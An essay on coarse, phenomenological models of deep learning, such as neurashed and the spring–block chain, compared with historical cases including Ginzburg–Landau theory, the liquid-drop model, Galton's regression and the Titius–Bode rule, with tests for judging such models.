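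The law of data separation shows how a simple law can be too narrow and how a wider regularity might replace it. Hangfeng He and Su reported in 2023 that in many well-trained networks every layer improves the separation of the classes by about the same factor. Shi and colleagues found that just as many networks break this law, and that one network trained with three different settings could give three very different patterns. But when they plotted the results against nonlinearity and noise, the departures turned out to be orderly. Stronger nonlinearity in the activation function made the later layers do more of the separation, and noise shifted it back towards the earlier ones.

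In other cases the limits are still unclear. Simon and colleagues note that how much different networks' representations seem to converge depends heavily on the similarity measure. Greenspan (2025), in *Is AI Physical?*, points out that researchers do not know which scaling laws are universal.

Most of these studies use small networks, so their findings may not hold for large ones. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, replies to sceptics that a phenomenon in a small network can become stronger in a large one, become weaker, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same cause. Liu bets that many will strengthen or transform, but would side with the sceptics if all of them weakened. The bet is reasonable, but allowing transformations makes it hard to disprove. Anyone who claims that a phenomenon has transformed needs to show that the two phenomena share a cause.

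The evidence supports a weaker premise than the argument assumes, namely that some large-scale quantities are regular across some range of networks. A modeller has to establish that range for each quantity.

### What a simple model has to keep

Su assigns a characteristic to each of three components of deep learning, the architecture, the algorithm and the data. Networks are hierarchical, training is iterative, and the information a network keeps about its data becomes compressed as training goes on. Su thinks a comprehensive theory is unlikely without all three, because deep networks outperform shallow ones, the path training takes affects how well the network generalises, and deep learning depends heavily on structure in the data.

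These facts show that the three characteristics matter in real networks, but not that a simple model with the same characteristics will behave like a real network. Su suggests that neurashed's success with several puzzles could mean that it and neural networks evolve in similar ways, but Bokulich's warning that similar patterns can have different causes applies here. Not every useful model needs all three characteristics, and Su allows that models without them can be informative in specific settings. The spring–block chain has a block for each layer, friction for nonlinearity and a random force for noise, but it reduces the data to a fixed distance that the chain must cover. That seems to be enough for the question Shi and colleagues ask, which is how the layers share the work.

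So the details a model must keep depend on its purpose. Data is the hardest to include, and some critics say the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, one for the structure in the data and one for how a network learns it. That seems right, but coarse models, like the derivations, still lack an account of the data's structure. In neurashed, for example, the modeller has to decide in advance how features depend on one another.

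Greenspan worries that physicists tend to over-value simplicity, for instance by treating everything as Gaussian, and that such assumptions may fail on messy web data and in systems with hidden engineering details. Greenspan still thinks physics is worth borrowing from, because physicists have long practised choosing a level of detail and working out where a description stops applying.

### From a coarse model to a full theory

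For Su, the main purpose of neurashed is to help theorists develop a full theory, though an engineer could use a coarse model without caring whether it leads to one. Su suggests looking next for what a neurashed node corresponds to in a real network, perhaps a group of neurons that often activate together. Shi and colleagues likewise hope that their model will inspire new theory. They observe that most deep learning theory works bottom-up from the network's equations, while physics, biology and economics also benefit from top-down approaches.

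Simon and colleagues accept both routes. They call the theory they want "learning mechanics", by analogy with the physics of motion, since training moves a network's weights under the influence of gradients. It would describe the course of training through coarse statistics and prioritise accurate predictions of typical behaviour over worst-case guarantees. They think the theory must ultimately be fundamental. Theorists can use coarse models and assumptions about weights or performance in the meantime, but should eventually explain the models' rules and these assumptions from first principles. They cite the spring–block chain as a phenomenological model that reproduces qualitative features of how networks separate classes.

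Research on sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss around the current weights, gives them an example of observation leading to theory. Experimenters noticed that sharpness often rises during training and then hovers near 2/η. Theorists later explained why it stops there, then described the path of training with a simpler equation. This is good evidence for starting with measurements, though the theorists started from an empirical law and not a phenomenological model.

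Sceptics say that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues answer that large modern networks are recent, that experiments on them are easy to run, and that most sciences took decades to mature. Commenters on online forums were friendly to their paper, but not all were persuaded. One critic thought they had made a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The critic said the field has mostly explained facts that were already known, and engineers reported that it had not helped them with language models. The critic treated µP as the notable exception, but added that people could also have found its rules by experiment or with a simple heuristic argument. Learning mechanics is also not meant to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so nobody could use it to audit one. Simon and colleagues would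 largely agree about the scope, since they leave the workings of individual networks to interpretability.

Another respondent, whose own research fits the programme, welcomed it and pointed out that deep learning reverses the usual order of discovery. Physicists knew Newton's laws long before they found relativity, which includes those laws as a limiting case, whereas deep learning theorists started with the exact rules of training. A coarse model can therefore only suggest which quantities to track and which consequences of those rules are worth deriving, rather than lead to unknown laws of training.

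It might also mislead, because a satisfying picture can stop people from looking further. Greenspan's example is Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to describe the planets. Greenspan says they predicted planetary motion as well as Kepler's laws did, but only Kepler's laws remained consistent with physics once Newton had explained gravity. Kepler's tables were in fact considerably more accurate, but a model can predict well enough to satisfy people and still give no hint of the underlying theory. This is a greater risk for Neurashed than it was for Ptolemy's model, because Neurashed offers one intuitive story for several puzzles and few numbers that could show the story to be wrong.

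Liu thinks publishing habits encourage such stories. Researchers need a compelling story to publish a phenomenon, and Liu admits to spending an inordinate amount of time on the packaging. Liu proposes publishing observations early instead, as blog posts with the raw data and the reasoning. The experiments should use toy models that anyone can rerun, ideally in a single notebook on an ordinary processor, and should measure the same system in many ways. They need not be useful or complete. One person might report a phenomenon, another connect it to something similar, and others supply a theory and a better algorithm. Liu does not want this approach to become a doctrine either, and in *When should I use physics of AI?* tells students to use it when it works.

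Liu is also less ready than Su to start modelling. Liu compares AI research to astronomy, where Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets, Kepler found the laws of their motion, and Newton explained those laws. Liu places AI research early in Tycho's stage, because most people measure only a handful of performance scores, and thinks researchers need to discover more phenomena before they have reason to model them. Simon and colleagues are more optimistic, and compare scaling laws and the behaviour of sharpness to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke. Liu cites the same two examples but thinks the list is far too short. If Liu is right, researchers are fitting today's coarse models to a small and unrepresentative sample of what networks do.

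## Cases from physics and statistics where a coarse model came first

Superconductivity is probably the best historical case for the claim that coarse models help theorists reach a full theory. Ginzburg and Landau proposed a coarse model in 1950, Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer published a microscopic theory in 1957, and Gor'kov derived the coarse model from the microscopic theory in 1959. The path to a full theory was less direct for the liquid-drop model of the nucleus and the statistics of heredity. The Titius–Bode rule for the distances of the planets once looked just as promising, but it did not lead to a fuller theory.

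### Landau's recipe for phase transitions

Iron stops being magnetic when it gets hot enough. In 1937 Lev Landau proposed a general way to describe such transitions without following the atoms, which Hohenberg and Krekhov (2014) set out in *An introduction to the Ginzburg-Landau theory of phase transitions and nonequilibrium patterns*. The theorist begins by choosing an order parameter ψ, a quantity that is zero on the hot, disordered side of the transition and nonzero on the cold, ordered side. For a magnet with one preferred axis, ψ is the magnetisation. The next step is to write the free energy, which a system at a fixed temperature minimises, as a power series in ψ. Symmetry removes some of the terms. Reversing every spin in the magnet leaves its energy the same, so only even powers of ψ can appear. Close to the transition ψ is small, and two terms are enough:

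F = F₀ + aψ² + ½bψ⁴

Landau took b to be positive and let a change sign at the transition temperature T_c, so that a = a₀(T − T_c)/T_c. Above T_c both terms are positive and the lowest energy is at ψ = 0. Below T_c the curve of energy against ψ has the shape of a W, with its two lowest points at

ψ² = −a/b = (a₀/b)(T_c − T)/T_c

The magnetisation should therefore grow as the square root of the distance below T_c, and be twice as large at 4% below T_c as at 1% below. The argument doesn't depend on atomic details, so it applies equally to magnets, fluids and alloys.

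### The Ginzburg–Landau equation

The Londons' 1935 theory explained why superconductors expel magnetic fields, but it had serious defects. In the Nobel lecture *On Superconductivity and Superfluidity*, Ginzburg (2003) recalls showing in 1944 that the theory did not work in strong fields. The theory also gave the boundary between superconducting and normal metal a negative energy, which would make such boundaries favourable. Experimenters saw the opposite in pure metals, and theorists could match their results only by adding a large surface energy with no justification.

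To apply Landau's recipe, Ginzburg and Landau needed an order parameter, and the choice was far from obvious. They postulated a complex function Ψ(r) that resembles the wave function of a single quantum particle. Blatter and Geshkenbein (2004) explain in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2003* why this was bold. Electrons obey the Pauli principle, which forbids two of them from occupying the same state, so nobody knew how one wave function could describe many electrons. The squared magnitude |Ψ|² gives the density of superconducting electrons, and spatial changes in the phase φ of Ψ drive a current.

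In the notation of Shirkov (2009), from *60 years of Broken Symmetries in Quantum Physics*, the free energy is

F = Fₙ + ∫ { a|Ψ|² + ½b|Ψ|⁴ + (1/2m*)|(−iħ∇ − (q/c)A)Ψ|² + B²/8π } dr

Fₙ is the free energy of the normal metal. The terms in a and b are Landau's expansion, and they determine how much superconductivity there is when nothing varies in space. The next term raises the free energy when Ψ changes quickly from one place to another. It also couples Ψ to the magnetic field B through the vector potential A, whose curl is B. The constants q and m* are the charge and mass of whatever carries the current, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The last term is the energy of the magnetic field.

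Minimising F with respect to Ψ gives the Ginzburg–Landau equation:

(1/2m*)(−iħ∇ − (q/c)A)²Ψ + aΨ + b|Ψ|²Ψ = 0

Without the last term, it would be Schrödinger's equation for a charged particle in a magnetic field. The last term limits the growth of Ψ. Minimising F with respect to A gives the current:

J = (q/m*)|Ψ|²(ħ∇φ − (q/c)A)

If |Ψ| is the same everywhere, taking the curl of both sides removes the phase, because the curl of a gradient is zero. This gives the London equation, with Λ = m*/(q²|Ψ|²), so the Londons' postulate is a special case of the new theory.

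Letting |Ψ| vary also solved the boundary problem. A magnetic field dies away inside a superconductor over a distance λ, the penetration depth, while Ψ recovers from a disturbance over a distance ξ, the coherence length. At a boundary, the metal loses some of the energy benefit of superconductivity over a distance ξ, but saves some of the energy needed to expel the field over a distance λ. The loss is greater than the saving, so the boundary has positive energy, when κ = λ/ξ is less than 1/√2, or about 0.71. The pure metals studied until then had much smaller values of κ, so their boundaries had positive energy, as needed to explain the experiments.

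Ginzburg and Landau disagreed about the charge q. Ginzburg suspected that it was an effective charge and might differ from the electron's charge e. Landau saw no reason why it should, and the paper adopted a compromise wording. Ginzburg later compared the theory with measurements and found that a charge of 2e to 3e fitted best. Landau objected that an effective charge could depend on temperature and composition, and so vary from place to place, which would make the equations mathematically inconsistent. Ginzburg had no answer to this. Neither of them considered that the charge could be 2e everywhere.

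### Abrikosov's vortices

Ginzburg and Landau predicted how strong a magnetic field would destroy superconductivity in a thin film, and that the transition would be abrupt in thick films and continuous in thin ones. *Type II Superconductors and the Vortex Lattice* (Abrikosov, 2003) describes how Nikolay Zavaritskii tested these predictions in Moscow. At first, theory and experiment agreed perfectly. But Zavaritskii's superior, Alexander Shalnikov, complained that metal deposited at room temperature gathers into droplets, and told him to keep the glass substrate at liquid-helium temperature. The films made this way were better, but they did not fit the theory.

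Abrikosov and Zavaritskii looked for a solution within the theory, partly because they found it beautiful. Ginzburg and Landau had done their calculations for small κ and written that the opposite limit "does not offer any intrinsic interest". Abrikosov worked out what happens when κ is greater than 1/√2 and found that the results matched the new films. Explaining an awkward result by assigning it to a neglected range of a constant would be weak evidence on its own. But Abrikosov then used the same equations to work out how a solid block of such a material would behave in a magnetic field, and got a result that nobody had expected.

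When boundaries lower the energy, the field can enter in thin tubes without destroying the superconductivity. Ψ falls to zero at the centre of each tube, and current circulates around it. Because Ψ can have only one value at each point, its phase must change by a whole number of full turns around the centre. One turn corresponds to a fixed magnetic flux, hc/q, where h is Planck's constant. These tubes, called vortices, repel one another and form a regular lattice. Abrikosov's original paper favoured a square lattice because of a numerical error, and other physicists later showed that a triangular one has slightly lower energy.

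Abrikosov had derived the lattice by 1953 but published it only in 1957, because Landau rejected the idea until Richard Feynman proposed vortices in superfluid helium. The calculated magnetisation agreed very well with measurements that Lev Shubnikov's group had made on lead–thallium alloys in 1937. The group had attributed the gradual transition they saw to impurities separating out in the cold. Experimenters still doubted that the lattice existed until neutron diffraction revealed it in 1964 and photographs showed it in 1967. According to Abrikosov, virtually all new superconducting compounds discovered since the early 1960s are of this second type.

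The prediction is impressive because the vortices follow from a complex Ψ and its coupling to the magnetic field, both of which Ginzburg and Landau had introduced for other reasons.

### Gor'kov's derivation

In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the microscopic theory of superconductivity, now called BCS after their initials. Vibrations of a metal's atoms create a weak attraction between electrons, which binds them into pairs. Unlike single electrons, the pairs can share one quantum state.

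In *Developing BCS ideas in the former Soviet Union*, Gor'kov (2011) recalls an autumn seminar at which Nikolay Bogolyubov presented a version of the theory. Landau kept asking for the physics behind the formalism, until Bogolyubov wrote Cooper's calculation of the pairing on the blackboard. The calculation gave Gor'kov, then a junior member of Landau's group, the idea of adding a function that describes the condensed pairs to the equations of the electrons. The original BCS theory had not identified an order parameter and did not cover superconductors whose state varies in space.

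In *Microscopic Derivation of the Ginzburg-Landau Equations in the Theory of Superconductivity*, Gor'kov (1959) showed that BCS theory reduces to the coarse equation close to the transition temperature. He found that Ψ is proportional to the wave function of the electron pairs, so the charge must be 2e. He also derived the constants a and b, previously free, from properties of the metal. In 1961 two groups measured the magnetic flux trapped in tiny superconducting cylinders and found that it came in multiples of hc/2e.

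The microscopic theory therefore kept the whole form of the 1950 equation. It corrected the charge, gave Ψ a physical meaning and showed where the equation is valid. Mathematicians took much longer to make the derivation rigorous. *Microscopic Derivation of Ginzburg-Landau Theory* (Frank, Hainzl and colleagues, 2011) gave the first complete proof, starting from BCS theory, which is itself a simplified description of electrons in a metal.

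It is less clear that the coarse equation helped anyone find the microscopic one. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer started from the attraction between electrons, not from Ψ. The best clue in the coarse theory was Ginzburg's estimate of the charge, and he expresses disappointment that he did not see what it meant. The history is better evidence that a coarse model can make correct predictions before the full theory exists, and can show theorists what to try to derive once it does.

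### Where Landau's theory fails

Landau's theory also contains an error that adjusting its constants cannot fix. It predicts the same critical exponents, the powers that describe behaviour near a transition, for every material and every number of dimensions. One of them, ν, describes how fast the correlation length (the distance over which different parts of the system vary together) grows near the transition. Landau's value is 1/2, but for magnets with one preferred axis and for fluids at their critical points, *Conformal bootstrap* (Rychkov, 2025) lists a measured value of about 0.63 and a calculated one of 0.62997.

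The error comes from replacing ψ by its average and ignoring fluctuations. Hohenberg and Krekhov show how the theory can be used to estimate the size of what it leaves out. Call the correlation length ξ and the number of dimensions d. Averaged over a region of width ξ, the squared fluctuations shrink as 1/ξ^(d−2) when the system approaches the transition. The squared average of ψ shrinks as 1/ξ². Their ratio is therefore

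fluctuations / average ∝ ξ^(4−d)

In more than four dimensions, the ratio goes to zero as ξ goes to infinity, so Landau's exponents are correct. In three dimensions, the ratio grows in proportion to ξ, so the average no longer describes the system close enough to the transition.

The theory fails close to the transition temperature, and how close depends on the material. In an ordinary superconductor, each electron pair is much larger than the spacing between electrons, which smooths out the fluctuations. Hohenberg and Krekhov estimate that the theory fails there only within about one part in 10¹⁴ of the transition temperature, which is too close to matter. In high-temperature superconductors, the pairs are much smaller, so fluctuations become important.

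Kenneth Wilson's renormalisation group, developed around 1971, corrected the exponents by accounting for fluctuations at every scale. It kept the order parameter and the emphasis on symmetry. Landau correctly treated most atomic details as irrelevant near a transition, but he mistakenly treated the number of dimensions as irrelevant too. Before Wilson's work, even the existence of simple scaling behaviour was controversial. Rychkov recounts from the proceedings of a 1970 conference in Kyiv that when Alexander Polyakov raised the subject, the Nobel laureate C. N. Yang replied that neither mathematics nor physical insight led conclusively to simple scaling.

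### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

George Gamow suggested in the late 1920s that an atomic nucleus behaves like a drop of liquid, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker turned the idea into a formula in 1935. The formula gives the binding energy B, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into separate protons and neutrons. With Z protons, A protons and neutrons altogether, and energies in millions of electronvolts (MeV), one common version is

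B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(A − 2Z)²/A + δ

Each particle attracts only its neighbours, so the binding grows in proportion to A. The second term accounts for particles at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electrical repulsion between protons. The fourth reduces the binding energy when the numbers of protons and neutrons differ. The fifth, δ, is 11.18/√A when both numbers are even, −11.18/√A when both are odd, and zero otherwise. The fourth and fifth terms come from quantum mechanics rather than the comparison with a liquid.

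For iron-56, with Z = 26 and A = 56, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Energy (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Attraction between neighbours | +882.0 |
| Surface | −260.5 |
| Electrical repulsion | −125.6 |
| Unequal numbers | −6.8 |
| Pairing | +1.5 |
| Total | 490.6 |
| Measured | 492.3 |

The error is about 0.3%. Iron is not a strict test, because physicists choose the five constants to fit measured nuclei, but the same constants work fairly well for thousands of nuclei. Physicists can also check one constant independently. Calculating the electrical energy of a uniformly charged sphere, using nuclear radii from other experiments, gives a coefficient of about 0.72, close to the fitted 0.711.

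The model became much more important at the end of 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Nobody had used the liquid drop to predict this, but within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used it to explain the result. A drop that stretches gains surface energy and loses electrical energy. In uranium the two effects nearly balance, so a small disturbance can split the nucleus. If uranium-236 splits into equal halves, the formula says that surface energy rises by about 177 MeV and electrical energy falls by about 360 MeV, so the split should release roughly 185 MeV. The measured release is about 200 MeV, including later decays of the fragments.

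Niels Bohr then used the pairing term to predict which uranium isotope undergoes fission by slow neutrons. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, with less than 1% uranium-235. Uranium-235 has an odd number of neutrons, so absorbing one more completes a pair and releases extra energy. Bohr concluded in early 1939 that uranium-235 must be responsible, and experiments on separated samples confirmed this in 1940.

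The formula's errors were also informative. Its predictions vary smoothly with the numbers of protons and neutrons, but nuclei with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 of either are unusually stable. For lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons, the formula gives a binding energy of 1,624 MeV, and the measured value is 1,636 MeV. The difference is under 1%, but 12 MeV is more than it takes to remove a neutron from the nucleus. The errors cluster around these "magic numbers", so they could not be random.

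Maria Goeppert Mayer, and independently Hans Jensen with two colleagues, explained the magic numbers in 1949. In their shell model, each proton or neutron moves in its own orbit, and a strong link between its spin and its orbital motion creates large gaps between groups of orbits. Walter Elsasser had noticed signs of shells in the 1930s, but few physicists followed this up, partly because independent orbits seemed incompatible with a nucleus that behaved like a dense drop, so the success of the drop model may well have delayed the better explanation.

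The shell model did not completely replace the liquid-drop model. In the 1960s Vilen Strutinsky combined the two by adding a shell correction to the drop's smooth energy. The correction also helps explain why uranium usually splits into unequal fragments, which the simple drop model does not explain. The shell model was phenomenological too, since Mayer and Jensen had postulated strong spin–orbit coupling because it reproduced the magic numbers. The liquid-drop model thus led to a better coarse model, and physicists still cannot derive the properties of heavy nuclei from the forces between quarks.

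### From Galton's families to Mendel's genes

Francis Galton studied heredity without knowing its mechanism. In 1886 he published a comparison of the heights of 928 adult children with their parents' average height, after scaling up the women's heights to match the men's. On average, the children were about two-thirds as far from the population mean as their parents, a pattern Galton called regression. If the parents were 3 inches above the mean, their children averaged about 2 inches above it.

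Galton's measurements of regression towards the mean were better than his explanation, which was that children inherit partly from their parents and partly from remoter, more ordinary ancestors. But his data also showed that the parents of unusually tall children were less exceptional than the children, which remote ancestors cannot explain. Regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated quantities with similar spreads.

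Breeders later turned the slope into a forecasting rule:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability h² is the fraction of the variation in the trait that parents pass on additively. Suppose ears of maize in a field average 200 mm long, and a breeder plants seed only from plants whose ears average 220 mm. With h² = 0.3, the next generation should average 206 mm. The breeder doesn't need to know anything about genes, and can estimate h² from a single round of selection.

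After the rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's work in 1900, many biologists thought that it conflicted with this kind of statistics. Mendel's peas were either round or wrinkled, whereas height varies smoothly. Ronald Fisher resolved the conflict in a 1918 paper, *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*. Fisher supposed that a trait depends on very many genes, each with a small effect. Everyone has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. If the effects simply add up, the variance from all the copies together is V_A, and half of it comes from the copies a person got from one parent. A parent and child share exactly one copy of every gene, so their covariance is ½V_A. The average of two unrelated parents has this same covariance with the child, but only half the variance of a single person. If V_P is the total variance of the trait, the slope of children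 on the parental average is

½V_A / ½V_P = V_A/V_P = h²

Fisher kept Galton's straight line relating children's heights to their parents' heights, but explained it by Mendelian inheritance. Tall parents owe part of their height to good nutrition or lucky combinations of genes, which they do not pass on in the same way as the effects of individual genes, so their children are on average closer to the mean. The breeder's equation follows from the same explanation.

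Fisher's theory also predicted that when the two copies of a gene interact, as in Mendel's dominance, siblings should resemble each other slightly more than parents and children do. This is because siblings share one copy of each gene on average, but share both a quarter of the time. In Karl Pearson and Alice Lee's height data, the correlation was about 0.54 between siblings and 0.51 between parents and children. This difference agrees with Fisher's prediction, but a shared childhood could also produce it.

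The breeder's equation has a more practical problem. Selection changes how common each gene is, which should eventually use up the variation and lower h². Yet in an Illinois experiment that began in 1896, researchers raised the oil content of maize from about 5% to around 20% over a century, far beyond anything in the original plants. Geneticists had long relied on the infinitesimal model, in which the genetic values within a family follow a bell curve centred on the parents' average, with a spread that does not depend on how extreme the parents are.

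Nick Barton, Alison Etheridge and Amandine Véber proved in 2017 when the infinitesimal model is justified. For a trait that depends additively on M genes of small and comparable effect, the model has an error of order 1/√M, because selection on the trait spreads over so many genes that it hardly changes any one of them. With 10,000 genes, the error should be around 1%, give or take a constant factor. The model can fail when a few genes have large effects or when selection continues for too many generations. Inbreeding reduces the variation within families by an amount that can be calculated from the theory.

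### A rule that stopped working

All these models survived well enough for people to remember them, which makes them a biased sample. The Titius–Bode rule is a useful counterexample because it passed two serious tests before it failed. Johann Titius published it in 1766 and Johann Bode made it famous a few years later. In units of the Earth's distance from the Sun, it gives the distances of the planets as

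0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

with n = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. Mercury gets only the 0.4.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

After William Herschel discovered Uranus, astronomers found that its distance from the Sun was within about 2% of the value predicted by the Titius–Bode rule. This encouraged them to search for a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter, and Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at almost exactly the predicted distance. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier started from roughly the rule's next distance when they calculated the position of an unseen planet that might be disturbing Uranus. They got the direction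 right, but the planet, Neptune, is much closer to the Sun than the rule predicts.

The rule is only an empirical law. Titius and Bode proposed no cause for the doubling, so astronomers could investigate it only by looking for more planets. Later theory supports little of the rule beyond the general spacing, and the constants 0.4 and 0.3 do not seem to have any physical meaning. Planets that orbit too close together disturb one another, so long-lived systems tend to have widely spaced orbits. In 1998 Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine generated random planetary systems, discarded those with orbits too close together to be stable, and found that similar rules fitted many of the rest about as well as the original rule fits the solar system.

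One or two correct predictions are therefore weaker evidence for a model than they seem. The Ginzburg-Landau equation had much stronger support than the Titius-Bode law because it covered many kinds of experiment, from thin films to alloys, and the same constants had to work in all of them.

### How far the analogy holds for neural networks

Superconductivity is a closer precedent for deep learning than Galton's work on regression, because deep learning theorists already know the equations of a network. Galton did not know Mendel's rules and could not have derived regression from them. By 1950, however, physicists had known the quantum mechanics of electrons and atomic nuclei for more than twenty years. They still lacked the idea of pairing, which picks out the part of those equations that matters for superconductivity. Theorists of neural networks may be in a similar position.

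Shirkov points out a logical gap between equations, such as those of mechanics, and the laws that describe what people observe, such as the motion of a planet. Phenomenology is useful because of this gap, even when the equations are known. For example, geneticists understood Mendelian inheritance for most of a century before anyone proved when the infinitesimal model follows from it, and breeders used the model successfully in the meantime.

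The closest parallel in physics may be the formation of patterns, to which Hohenberg and Krekhov devote the second half of their paper. When someone heats a thin layer of fluid from below, nothing moves until the temperature difference passes a threshold. Then the fluid organises itself into regular rolls. The equations of fluid flow date from the nineteenth century but are very hard to solve. Just above the threshold, the motion is a regular wave whose amplitude A varies slowly in space and time, and theorists can derive an equation for A:

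τ₀ ∂A/∂t = rA + ξ₀² ∂²A/∂x² − g|A|²A

Here r measures how far the system is above the threshold, and τ₀, ξ₀ and g are constants that depend on the fluid. The right-hand side has the same kinds of terms as the Ginzburg–Landau equation. Pattern-forming chemical reactions can also obey an equation of this type. But the derivation works only close to the threshold, and Hohenberg and Krekhov acknowledge that this is not necessarily the most interesting regime.

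Each of these derivations relies on some quantity being small. For Gor'kov it was the distance from the transition temperature, for the geneticists one over the square root of the number of genes, and for the fluid the distance above the threshold. For neural networks the obvious candidate is one over the width, which leads to the exact limits and corrections that theorists have already found. Nobody has shown that a similar small quantity would justify the rules of neurashed or the spring–block chain. Without one, theorists could be unable to say where the coarse model should hold, even if they knew every equation of the network.

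Symmetry is another weak point in the analogy. Landau could rule out most possible terms in the free energy because a magnet with its spins reversed has the same energy. Networks have symmetries too. For example, swapping two hidden neurons together with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. But this barely constrains how quickly a feature should grow when a training example activates it, so someone designing a model like neurashed has far more freedom than Landau had and less reason to expect the first choice to be right.

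A coarse model of deep learning may also have less time to prove useful than the Ginzburg–Landau equation had. Engineers replace architectures and optimisers every few years, and a regularity in one generation of networks may be missing from the next. Tin still behaves as it did in 1950, so physicists can keep returning to it with better theories.

The variables in neurashed should be much easier to interpret than Ψ in the Ginzburg–Landau theory of superconductivity. Nobody could look inside a superconductor in 1950 and see what Ψ was, and finding out took nine years and a new theory. If neurashed's amplification factors correspond to something real, experimenters can start looking for it in trained networks now, and can test a candidate by changing one thing and retraining the network.

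## How to judge a phenomenological model

Theorists agree that a coarse model of deep learning should match experiments, but disagree about how closely, and about whether it should describe the networks people use in practice or networks small enough to understand completely.

### Standards for a finished theory and for an early one

Simon and colleagues set seven standards for learning mechanics, the theory they expect to emerge. It should be fundamental, starting from a first-principles description of training, and mathematical, making quantitative and unambiguous statements about networks. It should be predictive, with each major claim confirmed by simple, repeatable experiments. It should be comprehensive, covering training, hidden representations and final weights together, but not in full detail, which would make it useless. It should also be intuitive, and useful to engineers, for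 example by greatly reducing the trial and error in choosing training settings. Lastly, it should be humble, meaning that people teach its limits along with the theory.

Liu's standards in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* are looser. Liu says researchers should control the system they study, describe it from many angles and learn something new from it. For the last of these, "qualitative is sufficient, quantitative is even better". In *Physics of AI* (Liu, 2026), Liu counts a prediction as a success if it is broadly consistent with new experiments. Matching the trend may be enough when Liu feels lazy or tolerant, but not when Liu feels obsessive.

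Simon and colleagues, by contrast, write that "no mechanics is a qualitative science". Much of this disagreement is about timing, because they describe a mature theory and Liu describes what to do now. But they also expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted systems, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture of realistic ones. Liu starts with small, handcrafted systems. If those turn out to be exceptions, a model could describe them perfectly and still mislead people about large networks, so Liu's advice to move gradually from small systems to large ones is very important.

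### Levins, Box and useful falsehoods

Ecologists had a similar argument in the 1960s. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, pointed out that a faithful model of an ecosystem might need 100 simultaneous equations, with some parameters that would each take a lifetime to measure. Even if someone solved them, the answer would be too complicated to mean anything to us. Ecologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality to make precise predictions about particular populations. Physicists who moved into ecology usually gave up realism and used general predator–prey equations that ignore time lags. Levins preferred to give up precision, using models that specify only whether one quantity rises or falls with another.

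Deep learning theorists make similar tradeoffs. A scaling law fitted to one family of language models is precise and realistic but not general. The solution for deep linear networks is precise and applies to many datasets, but the networks are unrealistic. Neurashed is imprecise.

With any simplified model, a result may come from the simplification and not from the system. Levins gives the example of a theorem that species with a high growth rate r have smaller populations on average. It follows from a standard equation for population growth, but adding deaths from predation at a rate p can reverse it:

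dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K − px

Here x is the population and K is the largest population that the environment can support. If r is greater than p, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. Levins recommended studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications, and trusting the results they share: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". By this standard, the claim that networks learn the dominant patterns in their data first is fairly secure, because it holds for both deep linear networks and lazy networks, which are simplified in different ways.

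Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that a modeller can sometimes improve generality, realism and precision together. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, agreed, but said this is possible only while a model is well short of the best available, after which improving one quality means giving up some of another. Coarse models of deep learning are probably still well short of that point, so their designers can't yet use the trade-off to excuse vagueness.

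In *Science and Statistics* (1976), the statistician George Box observed that no real measurements follow a bell curve exactly and no real relationship is perfectly straight, yet statisticians get useful results by assuming both. Since all models are wrong, he argued, adding detail will not produce a correct one, and scientists should worry about serious errors rather than minor ones. Levins likewise judged a model by whether it generates testable hypotheses about important problems. But under both views anyone can call a false model useful, so it helps to have specific tests.

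### Seven working tests

A model of grokking illustrates most of the tests that follow from these standards. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data until much later, when its test performance suddenly improves. A common example is a network that learns addition on a clock face from part of the addition table. Liu (2023), in *What does a good ML theory look like?*, explains the delay as a journey. The network first finds a solution with large weights that memorises the training examples. Weight decay then shrinks the weights until the network reaches a smaller solution that generalises. If w is the overall size of the weights and γ is the strength of weight decay,

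dw/dt = −γw,  so  t = (1/γ)·ln(w_A/w_B)

where t is the delay, and w_A and w_B are the sizes of the weights at the memorising and generalising solutions. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay. Liu and colleagues found this inverse relation in their experiments.

Before modelling a phenomenon, a theorist should check that it is robust. Liu suggests changing the random seed, the network and the data to see whether it persists. Grokking is fairly robust, since it occurs in transformers and simpler networks, and on images as well as arithmetic, although Liu and colleagues had to start with unusually large weights to produce it on images. The information bottleneck is riskier to model, because researchers dispute whether networks with ReLU activations show it.

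Each quantity in the model should also correspond to something measurable. Anyone can calculate w from a network's weights at any training step, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure neurashed's amplification factors. The same concept can also be measured in more than one way. Levins, for example, gives two formulas for how widely a species spreads over habitats. For a species that spends 90% of its time in one habitat and 10% in another, one formula gives a breadth of 1.38 habitats and the other gives 1.22. If a conclusion holds for only one of two equally reasonable measures, it may reflect the choice of measure rather than the system being modelled.

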